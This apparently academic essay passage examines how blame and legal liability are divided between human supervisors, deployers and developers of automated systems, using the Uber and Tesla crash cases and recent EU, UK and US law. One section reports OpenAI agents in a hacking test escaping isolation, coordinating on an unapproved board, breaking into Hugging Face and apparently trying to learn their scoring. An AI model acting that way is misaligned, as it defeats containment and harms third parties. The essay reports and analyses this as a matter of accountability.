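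Uber had added the one-second pause because it worried the car would brake violently for hazards that weren't there. When the pause ended, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the braking limit Uber had set, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe.

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies thought that the two systems' radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes couldn't handle commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with slightly different movements by the pedestrian. The car's own braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, found that a standard Volvo either avoided a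 test dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

### What the safety driver could have done

The car sounded its alert a fifth of a second before hitting Herzberg, too late for anyone to respond usefully. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* describes the car as Level 3, which would normally have allowed Vasquez to look away until it alerted her. But Uber's rules required its safety drivers to watch the road constantly and keep their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake. Her duty to watch the road therefore came from her job and did not depend on the car's level.

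The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and concluded that this would probably have been enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This window is close to the average takeover times in driving research, though someone already watching the road should respond faster than someone called back to it. The estimate may be a little generous because it is based on how a driver would react, while a supervisor also has to judge whether the car is about to brake by itself. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent.

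Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down instead of at the road, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Records showed that her personal phone was streaming a television programme. According to Newsday (2023), her lawyers said this phone was on the passenger seat and she was reading work messages on another. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully because it rarely fails. That makes her lapse predictable but doesn't completely excuse it, since streaming a programme is a choice.

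Uber made the lapse more likely and its consequences worse. About five months before the crash, it had cut the number of safety drivers in each car from two to one, so the remaining driver sometimes had to look away to enter notes on a tablet. A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and changed the frequency of its own radar so that Volvo's braking could stay switched on. Uber could evidently have taken these precautions earlier.

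An attentive driver would probably have prevented the death even though Uber had switched off Volvo's automatic braking, and that braking, if left on, might well have prevented it even though Vasquez, the safety driver, was distracted. If both are true, Vasquez's inattention and Uber's decision about the brakes each have a degree of responsibility of 1, the maximum, under Chockler and Halpern's definition. Vasquez was not a pure moral crumple zone, because she had some ability to prevent the death.

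### One prosecution and one settlement

Elish recounts that the first headlines were about a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. Within days, after the release of video from inside and outside the car, coverage turned to Vasquez, the safety driver, and the Tempe police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. The NTSB first described the software's failures two months later.

The outside video could have helped Vasquez, because Herzberg became visible in it only about two seconds before impact. NTSB investigators visited the road at night and found that they could see much better than the video suggested. The video could therefore lead viewers to underestimate what an attentive driver could have done, but many seem to have been influenced more by seeing Vasquez look down.

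The local prosecutor had worked with Uber before, so another county's prosecutor reviewed the evidence. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) concluded, without explaining why, that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Polk also sent the case back and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation, arguing that Uber should share the blame and that a crash was bound to happen eventually once it had put her in the car alone. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road. These arguments match different steps in the path model of blame,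 since the prosecutor stressed her obligation and the defence stressed the conditions that made it hard to meet. The county attorney said the sentence reflected both mitigating and aggravating factors, Newsday reports, but didn't say how much Uber's conduct had counted.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. The company therefore bore at least some of the financial cost, but only its employee faced criminal punishment.

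The outcome clearly supports the first half of the claim, that supervisors attract blame. Vasquez wasn't driving, so she could be blamed only because her job was to watch the road. It is less clear whether her presence protected Uber. In the letter clearing the company, Polk didn't cite Vasquez's conduct as a reason, and prosecutors might have decided that Uber's mistakes were careless but not criminal even if the car had been empty. But with nobody else to charge, they might have been under more pressure to charge the company.

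The NTSB's findings may have added to the blame on Vasquez, although its reports don't determine fault and American law bars their use in civil suits for damages. The agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. A newspaper reader who learns that the driver's inattention was "the main cause" is likely to conclude that she was at fault.

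Ordinary customers can face prosecution too. Newsday also describes a December 2019 crash in California in which a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, in what was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partly automated driving system.

### Who was supervising whom in *Benavides v. Tesla*

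Another Tesla crash led to a very different result for the manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was supposed to watch the road at all times. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car went through a T-junction at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died, and he was badly injured.

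The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts that both sides accepted. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator to go faster while the system kept steering. About a minute before the crash, a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The car's sensors then detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but the car neither sounded an alarm nor braked. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before impact and displayed a visual alert that McGee had little chance of seeing.

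McGee had much more time to react than Vasquez. He acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph, and that nothing had prevented him from avoiding the crash. There was therefore little doubt that he could have prevented the harm, and the trial was mostly about whether Tesla was also at fault.

Tesla argued that McGee was supervising the car. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) said that he alone caused the crash, because he was speeding, looking for his phone and pressing the accelerator, and that no car in the world in 2019 would have stopped in those circumstances. Tesla said that it had warned him repeatedly. McGee had testified that he knew responding to stop signs was his job, not the car's. Tesla also warned that any safety feature might embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others,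 so making manufacturers pay for the reckless few would discourage them from offering such features.

The victims' side argued, in effect, that Tesla should have been supervising McGee. They said Autopilot was defective because drivers could switch it on in places it wasn't designed for, it didn't do enough to make sure they were paying attention, and it didn't brake for obstacles outside the car's lane. The owner's manual said the steering function was only for highways and other limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers use it on the two-lane road where McGee crashed.

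The strongest evidence for this argument was McGee's record. In three months of owning the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout he would often pull over, shift the car into park and back into drive, and carry on using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's system had recorded all this, but the company hadn't retrained him or significantly restricted his use of the feature. Like Uber, which had camera footage it didn't watch, Tesla had a way to find out that a supervisor wasn't paying attention but made little use of it.

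Tesla's marketing was also hard to reconcile with its defence. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025) describes a 2016 advertisement in which the company told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it. But he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle, and a supervisor who expects the machine to catch a hazard has less reason to look for it.

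The case against Tesla was weakest on causation. The victims' own experts accepted that McGee could have been distracted by his phone in a car without Autopilot, and that blocking Autopilot on that road wouldn't have stopped him from accelerating. They argued that he had become complacent because he was confused about what the system could do. Research on how people monitor machines makes this plausible, but proving it about one driver on one evening is much harder than showing that a Volvo would have braked.

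### How the jury divided the fault

Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation. She let the jury consider whether the design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers. Fortune (2025) reports that she also allowed the victims' side to seek punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim, because a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had acted "in reckless disregard of human life".

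In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Marquette Law School (2025), Tesla had to pay over $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, about $243 million in total. McGee wasn't a defendant, so the jury's finding reduced the compensation Tesla owed but didn't require him to pay anything.

Each percentage point of fault assigned to McGee saved Tesla about $1.3 million in compensation. Blaming a supervisor can therefore save a manufacturer a lot of money even if the supervisor pays nothing. But McGee's two-thirds share of the fault didn't reduce the punitive damages, which made up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owed.

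Avery's mock jurors blamed the driver even more, with an average rating of 12.5 on a scale from 0 (the driver's fault) to 100 (the AI's). The comparison is rough, because the mock jurors read only short reports, in which the car had told the driver to take over. The real jurors sat through a trial and heard about design choices, warnings and Tesla's public statements. They may have blamed Tesla more because they learned what it could have done differently, or because they came to dislike it.

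Tesla made the second argument in its motion, complaining that the victims' lawyers had inflamed the jury with evidence about Elon Musk, its chief executive, about other accidents and about how the company had handled data from the car. Alicke's theory predicts that dislike stirred up by such evidence can affect judgements of fault. But how Tesla described Autopilot and what it knew from other accidents could also bear directly on whether it had been careless, so jurors who considered them were not necessarily biased. Electrek (2026) reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for conduct in the litigation that she described as "willful" and "deliberate".

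Someone who runs a stop sign at 62 mph in an ordinary car while looking for a phone would usually bear all the fault. McGee bore 67%, less than that driver because a machine was involved, but much more than a passenger would bear in a car that needs no supervision. Similarly, the monitors studied by Shank and colleagues got less blame than people who decided alone. For the second half of the claim, the verdict is evidence that a supervisor's gross carelessness can reduce a company's liability without removing it.

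### The appeal

Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in a decision made public in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" what the jury found, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports. Tesla then appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit (No. 26-10858).

Business groups support Tesla there. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that manufacturers need not build products that withstand every misuse, and that ordinary buyers in 2019 didn't expect a car to monitor them with a camera or restrict where they could use Autopilot. It also says that extra features have drawbacks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane, for example, may brake for hazards that don't exist and get hit from behind. Uber gave a similar reason for suppressing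 its test car's braking. The point is reasonable for automatic braking, but it is a weaker argument against closer monitoring of a driver whom the car has already detected ignoring the road 23 times.

In September 2026, the victims' side told the court that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Curley reported on 9 November that Tesla was again urging the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending then.

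The court could change how much a supervisor's fault protects a manufacturer. If it accepts that McGee's carelessness was the only cause, Tesla will be cleared. It could also uphold the finding of fault but reduce the punitive damages. Tesla says Florida law caps them at three times the compensation it owes after subtracting McGee's share, which would make the cap about $127 million. Under that method, the more fault a jury assigned to a supervisor, the less compensation the manufacturer would owe and the lower the cap on its punitive damages would be. Tesla also argues that it should owe no punitive damages, because a Florida appeals court rejected them in a similar case, *Tesla v. Banner*, earlier in 2025.

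### A coding agent and a break-in

With software agents, the supervisor may be an engineer who gave an agent a task and had no reason to expect an emergency. In February 2026, news reports linked outages at Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services, to an AI coding agent. Amazon blamed user error.

That explanation may be correct, but "user error" can describe very different failures. An engineer might have read a destructive command carefully and still approved it, in which case better training might help. Or the engineer might have approved it as the latest of a hundred routine requests, and Anthropic's test of how people review an agent's requests suggests that training would do little about that. Someone might also have given the agent more access than it needed. That mistake came before the agent did anything, and nobody may have had a chance to review the harmful step,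 so it calls for stricter limits on access.

The users of an agent that can change Amazon's own cloud systems are presumably Amazon's staff. If so, blaming the user shifts responsibility within the company, to an employee from the software and from whoever decided how to use it. That employee would be a moral crumple zone if they had little chance to prevent the outage. Amazon's statement shows how a company explains its own failure, not how customers or a court would judge it.

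In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

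Attention here went to the developer. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and California sued the company on 16 November 2026. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the suit alleges the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI was developer, deployer and supervisor at once, because it had built the agents, decided to run the test and was responsible for containing them. There was no separate operator, such as a nurse or driver, who could be blamed. "User error" by an employee also seems an unconvincing explanation, since it is hard to imagine one person following 1,200 agents closely enough.

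The contrast with Amazon fits the idea that a nearby supervisor draws blame away from a developer, but the cases differ in too many other ways to establish that. Amazon's agent was linked to outages in Amazon's own service, while OpenAI's agents attacked another organisation. Amazon was giving its own account of events, while OpenAI was accused by a state government. A lawsuit is also only an allegation. If the case goes to trial, the word "foreseeable" will matter, because a developer that had good reason to expect its containment to fail can't easily excuse itself by saying it relied on that containment.

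### Cases that never reach a verdict

These cases are not a fair sample of failures. Fortune reports that lawsuits over Tesla crashes are often dismissed or settled, and WYSU (2025), a public radio station, says that few have gone to trial because Tesla often settles. Leaving out these cases could bias the picture in either direction. When a manufacturer settles, it pays, but outsiders may never learn how much or whether it accepted any fault, so counting only prosecutions and verdicts overstates the share of the total cost that supervisors bear. When a court dismisses a suit because the driver was clearly at fault, the manufacturer pays nothing and the case gets little attention, which makes the supervisors' share look smaller than it is.

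The Tempe case shows that even a famous crash can leave an uneven public record. Vasquez's prosecution lasted nearly three years and produced hearings, statements and a sentence. Uber settled with the family quickly, which left reporters much less to write about. Someone who followed the case in the news could easily conclude that only the safety driver had faced consequences.

Minor accidents and successful rescues are even harder to count. The NTSB found that between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In one of the other four, the safety driver took control to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car instead. If the driver had steered into an empty space, the intervention would have been better evidence that supervision can work, but it would not have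 been on the list of crashes. Records of harm therefore leave out most of what supervisors do well.

A single well-documented case can still disprove a general rule. *Benavides* shows that having a human supervisor, even a reckless one, doesn't always protect a manufacturer from a large verdict, though an appeals court may change the result. The Therac-25 accidents show that a machine's operator doesn't always take the blame. To learn what usually happens, researchers would need a complete record of failures for some type of machine, with how long each supervisor had to respond, any charges that followed and what every party paid, including in confidential settlements.

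## Laws that decide when a supervisor is liable

Prosecutors charged Vasquez, and jurors divided the fault between McGee and Tesla, under general laws about carelessness and defective products. Lawmakers have since written rules specifically for automated systems. These can put the loss on the person watching the machine, the organisation using it or the company that built it. Much older rules about people in charge of other people still apply and raise many of the same questions.

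### Employers, managers and commanders

Under English and American law, vicarious liability makes employers pay for harm that employees wrongfully cause while doing their jobs, even if the employer is blameless. Courts justify the rule on the grounds that the employer profits from the work, controls how employees do it and can more easily pay or insure. These reasons don't excuse the employee. The employer usually has to pay only if the employee did something wrong, so a hospital isn't vicariously liable for a nurse who took reasonable care.

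The employee also remains liable. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), an English lorry driver carelessly reversed into his father, who worked with him. Their employer's insurer compensated the father, then sued the son in the employer's name to recover the money, and won in the House of Lords. British insurers later agreed among themselves not to bring such claims in ordinary cases, so employees seldom pay.

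Supervising someone doesn't by itself make a manager liable for that person's mistakes. In *Stone v Cartwright* (1795), an English court ruled that the manager of a coal mine didn't have to pay for damage done by workers he had hired, because they worked for the mine's owner. Some American courts made an exception for surgeons. In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), Pennsylvania's highest court compared the doctor in charge of an operation to the captain of a ship, and let a jury decide whether he should pay for an intern's mistake in treating a newborn's eyes. At the time, patients couldn't sue charity hospitals in Pennsylvania. Many courts dropped this "captain of the ship" doctrine after hospitals lost their immunity from lawsuits, which suggests that courts had held surgeons liable partly because nobody else could be made to pay.

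A court could treat the triage software as another employee and make the hospital pay for the software's mistakes. But vicarious liability normally starts from a wrong by the employee, and software has no legal duties to breach. Nguyen and colleagues point out that under current law, courts have to trace an AI system's actions back to a person or a company. A court could ask whether a human who gave the man the same low rank would have been careless. But that comparison may not be fair, because software makes some mistakes no nurse would make and avoids others that nurses make often.

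It is also unclear who the software's employer would be. A nurse's employer usually controls both when the nurse works and how, but with software that ranks patients, the hospital decides when to use it and the developer decides how it ranks them, which an update can change overnight. Employers also generally aren't liable for what employees do entirely for their own purposes, which English judges have called a "frolic" since the 1830s. A court that applied this exception might find nobody liable in the cases where an AI acts most independently, such as when an agent told only to make money decides to rob a bank.

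An employer can also be liable for negligent supervision, meaning its own carelessness in training or watching over an employee. The victim must show that the employer knew or should have known of the danger and did too little about it. Many American courts also require proof that the employee did something wrong, which causes the same difficulty with software. Otherwise this rule suits machines better, because it concerns what people did. A hospital might be liable for ignoring a series of bad rankings, or for giving one nurse four seconds per patient. The nurse could also be liable for ordinary carelessness. But a court would compare the nurse with a reasonable nurse in the same conditions, so a lack of time or information should help the defence.

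Criminal law goes further with military commanders. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, has been in force since 1 July 2002. It makes commanders personally guilty of crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish them. The soldiers who committed the crimes remain guilty.

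A case can depend on the words "within their power". In 2016, the court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, of crimes his troops had committed in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges hadn't properly considered the limits on what he could do from another country. The judges had to consider Bemba's capacity to prevent the crimes, whereas most participants ignored Robyn's capacity to prevent the crash.

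Command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and a machine can't have criminal intent. Prosecutors would instead have to show that the commander's own decision to use the weapon was a crime.

### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Annex III of the Act lists ranking emergency patients as a high-risk use, so it would cover the triage software in a European hospital.

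Article 14 requires the developer, which the Act calls the provider, to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears dangerous.

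Neither article gives the overseer any personal duty. A private hospital that assigned an untrained nurse could be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but the nurse could not. The developer's duty is separate from the hospital's, so a hospital's appointment of a good supervisor doesn't excuse a developer whose system nobody could supervise.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a list of suspects. Article 14 generally requires two qualified people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Each of them has a veto, like the two nurses, so under Chockler and Halpern's definition each would be fully responsible for a wrongful arrest that both had approved.

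These duties haven't started yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, such as medical devices, that certain EU safety laws already regulate. Triage software could also count as a medical device, so its developer might dispute which date applies.

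A system on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its developer significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using old triage software for years without having to give its overseers the training or authority that Article 26 requires. Articles 14 and 26 also don't apply directly to cars, which the Act leaves to separate EU rules for vehicles.

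The 2026 amendments also weakened a training duty that has applied to developers and deployers of all AI systems since 2 February 2025. Developers and deployers originally had to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures to help staff learn about it, without having to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. A nurse who starts supervising software before December 2027 therefore has a weaker right to proper training than one who starts later.

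The AI Act also doesn't compensate victims, so the dead man's family would have to sue under other laws. They might use a breach of Article 14 or 26 as evidence that the developer or hospital was careless.

### Defective software under EU law

One of those other laws is the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. A directive from 1985 still covers products that went on the market earlier. Under both, a manufacturer must pay for death, injury and some other losses caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. The new Directive makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. It also makes developers liable for defects caused by later updates under their control, so the developer of the triage software would still be liable if its overnight update made the software defective.

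The Directive's most important provision for supervision is Article 13, which prevents a manufacturer from paying a victim less because someone else's act or omission contributed to the harm along with the defect. The family could therefore recover their full loss from the developer of defective triage software even if the nurse should have noticed the mistake. The developer might then recover some of the money from the hospital under national law, but the family wouldn't bear the risk that the hospital couldn't pay.

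The result is different when the supervisor is also the victim. If Robyn was injured when the partly automated car crashed, a court could reduce or refuse compensation because Robyn was partly at fault. A pedestrian injured in the same crash could claim the full amount from the manufacturer. Both would first have to show that the car was defective.

Developers may still use supervision to argue that a product had no defect. Courts must consider how much safety people are entitled to expect, given factors such as the product's instructions and foreseeable use. A developer could say that nobody is entitled to expect perfect rankings when the manual requires a nurse to check each one. The family could reply that it was foreseeable that busy nurses would approve rankings without much checking.

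The EU has postponed Article 14 of the AI Act, but once it applies, the family will have a further argument. If a product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, the Directive requires courts to presume that the product is defective unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. Courts might then have to presume that software is defective if it gives nurses no practical way to spot or correct an error.

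### The user-in-charge in British law

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* instead removes the duty to supervise. A car can pass the Act's self-driving test only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car such as McGee's would fail, so the Act would not have protected him.

The "user-in-charge" of an approved car is the person who could take the controls but isn't using them. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* compares this arrangement to Level 3. If the car runs a red light while its self-driving feature is on, the user-in-charge commits no offence. Each approved car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or other body generally responsible for ensuring that the car continues to drive safely and legally. The government can suspend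 or withdraw the car's approval if it commits a traffic infraction. This moves responsibility for the driving from the individual to an organisation, usually the developer, which faces regulation rather than a conviction for careless driving.

The immunity covers how the car is driven, not the user-in-charge's condition or qualifications, so a user-in-charge can still commit an offence by being drunk or having no licence. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or illegal parking if the user chooses to walk away from the car. The user loses the immunity by deliberately tampering with the car so that it drives itself where it shouldn't.

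The most important limit on the immunity applies when the car issues a "transition demand", which requires the user-in-charge to take control by the end of a set period. The user keeps the immunity during that period but normally loses it afterwards. A user who sleeps through the demand can therefore be guilty of a driving offence, even though the car was driving itself when the period began.

The Act also sets requirements for how the car hands over control. So far as is reasonably practicable, the rules for approving cars must ensure that users, including those with disabilities, can perceive the demand to take over, and that there is enough time to prepare and take control. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime, warn the user again when time runs out, and deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. The Act doesn't set a number of seconds, but a half-second warning like those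 in some road tests plainly wouldn't be enough.

If the car breaks the rule about dealing safely with an unresponsive user, the user keeps the immunity for offences that result. For example, a user who ignores the demand to take over wouldn't be guilty of an offence that resulted from the car stopping in the fast lane, if its approval required it to stop somewhere safe. Elish worried that if an autopilot hands over correctly and things then go wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed. The British rule avoids this problem by requiring the car to deal safely with a missed handover.

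It also protects users who take over just before a crash, after the car has got into a dangerous position. They aren't guilty of an offence resulting from what the car did if they drive as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances. A court would therefore have to consider how little time they had.

To qualify for the immunity, users must prove that they were in charge of the car but not controlling it, and that any transition period hadn't ended. This proof will often depend on the car's own records, so a user who can't get them could lose an immunity that the Act was meant to provide. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists access to such data as one of the main issues still to settle.

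The immunity applies only to offences, so it doesn't determine who compensates an injured pedestrian. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, gave insurers the job of compensating victims of accidents involving automated vehicles. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer.

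Nobody can use the immunity yet, because it requires an approved car and the part of the Act on approving cars wasn't in force when the government's legislation website updated its text in June 2026. Some less central provisions have started. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, the offence of tampering with a vehicle expanded on 1 January 2026 to cover self-driving equipment and software. A permit scheme for automated passenger services followed in May.

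According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, full implementation, including approval of self-driving cars, is expected in the second half of 2027. The details could change before then. The Act lets ministers adjust how existing traffic laws apply to users-in-charge, and the government asked about users' responsibility for offences in a call for evidence that closed in March 2026.

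### California's ban on blaming the AI

A California law known as AB 316 bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts, which describes the ban as narrow. Under this law, the triage developer couldn't argue that the software had learned its own way to rank patients and that nobody had told it to ignore back pain.

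The ban leaves open who pays, because the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still lets defendants present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and anyone else's fault. The California Legislature clarified the ban's effect on other defences in a September 2025 amendment, shortly before the bill became law. A developer can therefore still argue that the nurse was at fault, even though it can't blame its software. In California, defendants generally pay only their own share of damages for pain and suffering, so shifting fault to the nurse could save the developer a lot of money.

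The ban could make things worse for supervisors. When Nguyen and colleagues told mock jurors that an AI system couldn't bear fault, some of them moved its share of the blame to the user or the victim. Defendants who can no longer argue that the machine acted independently may have more reason to blame the nearest human. There isn't yet good evidence on whether this happens in California courts, and a jury might just as easily blame the company.

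The ban also applies to supervisors, because it covers anyone who "used" the AI, which could include the nurse as well as the hospital. The nurse couldn't argue that the software had acted on its own. The law still allows arguments about foreseeability and the nurse's own conduct, such as that the man's blood pressure wasn't on the screen and that nobody could have foreseen the danger in four seconds.

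### Dividing fault in Colorado

Colorado's law deals more directly with how developers and deployers share a loss, but it covers fewer kinds of harm. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026 (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a home or a loan. If such a decision breaks state laws against discrimination, a court must decide how much of the fault lies with the developer and how much with the deployer. The family of the man with the torn aorta couldn't use this rule unless the software had ranked him low because of a trait such as his race.

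Suppose an employer buys software that ranks job applicants. The software unlawfully ranks older applicants lower, and a recruiter approves the rankings without looking at them. The developer and the employer would share the fault. The recruiter would not be assigned a share, but a court would probably count the recruiter's carelessness as the employer's. A careless supervisor could therefore reduce the developer's share, and the employer would bear the loss instead of the supervisor.

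The developer is liable only if the employer used the software in a way that the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. For example, the developer wouldn't be liable under this rule if the employer used shift-scheduling software to choose whom to hire. But under the law, neither side can use the automation as a defence for breaching its existing legal duties.

Colorado law also generally voids a contract term that makes the employer cover any damages for discrimination, including damages for the developer's own mistakes. Without this rule, a developer with more bargaining power could demand such a term. The developer can still keep the protection if the employer used the product in an unintended way and the developer had supplied the required information about its uses and limits. Either company can also buy insurance.

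Colorado also defines what human review has to involve. People who receive an unfavorable decision can ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide if it is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, receive training, consider the available primary evidence and know the system's main limits. The reviewer also must not simply default to the system's answer.

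This definition covers much of what someone needs to prevent a harm, but neither it nor Article 26 of the EU's AI Act mentions time. A reviewer with four seconds per case would still fail Colorado's test if that was too short to consider the evidence, so the reviewer has a reason to complain to the employer before anything goes wrong.

The review comes after the decision, so the law doesn't require anyone to approve each ranking in advance. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the right to a review. Until 2030, the attorney general generally has to give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed before taking action. Someone who suffers discrimination can still sue under the older laws, and the new law determines how the companies share the fault.

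### Lawyers who rely on other people's citations

Lawyers are among the few supervisors who already face personal penalties when someone else relies on AI. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which nearly every state has adopted in some form, lawyers who supervise others must make reasonable efforts to ensure that those people follow professional rules. But under Rule 5.1, a supervisor is responsible for a colleague's misconduct only if they ordered or approved it, or knew about it in time to limit the damage and failed to act. In July 2024, the association advised that the duty to supervise covers how lawyers and staff use generative AI.

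Courts can also punish supervisors for their own failure to check. In July 2025, federal judge Anna Manasco sanctioned three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow in *Johnson v. Dunn*, a prisoner's lawsuit against a former head of Alabama's prisons. Matthew Reeves had used ChatGPT to add citations to two motions without verifying them, and the citations were false. William Cranford had drafted the motions. William Lunsford led the practice group and his name was on both motions, but he hadn't checked the citations.

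Manasco publicly reprimanded all three, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also ordered them to show her decision to their clients, opposing lawyers and the judges in their other cases. Having a supervisor didn't reduce Reeves's punishment, and Lunsford was punished even though Reeves was the one who had used ChatGPT.

The judge sanctioned the lawyers but not their firm, because she found that the firm had acted reasonably to prevent this kind of misconduct. An employer normally can't escape vicarious liability by showing that it behaved well. But these sanctions punished misconduct and didn't compensate anyone for a loss, so the judge could reasonably treat the firm differently from its lawyers.

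The sanction against Lunsford is easier to defend than much of the blame supervisors receive in experiments, because he could have checked the citations, or had someone else check them, before the motions reached the court.

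## Proposals for assigning liability to supervisors

Punishing Lunsford for not checking the citations is fairly easy to defend, because he could have checked them. Most proposals for new liability rules concern supervisors who had less chance to prevent the harm. They differ on who should pay instead and on how to treat a supervisor who could have done more.

### Drivers who share control with a car

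In *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicle* (2024), Widen, a law professor, and Koopman, an engineer who specialises in self-driving car safety, drafted a model statute for American states. It would create a legal category called the "computer driver", which would be negligent if it took less care than an attentive, unimpaired person would in similar circumstances. The manufacturer would pay for that negligence (Koopman, *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, 2023).

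Holding a self-driving car to the standard of a careful human driver would simplify many cases. If a self-driving car ran a red light and hit someone, the victim wouldn't need engineers to testify about how the software should have worked. It would be enough to show that a careful person would have stopped. The standard would also help keep liability with the states rather than the federal government, which Widen and Koopman (2023) want to do in *Winning the Imitation Game*. American states regulate drivers and the federal government regulates vehicle equipment, so it is unclear who is in charge once equipment does the driving.

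Writing rules is harder when a person and a computer driver share the work. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) distinguishes four modes: conventional, autonomous, testing and supervisory. A Level 2 car such as McGee's would be in supervisory mode. Koopman says the two most important rules for that mode are that the car must have effective driver monitoring and that the driver must intervene when a reasonable person would know to.

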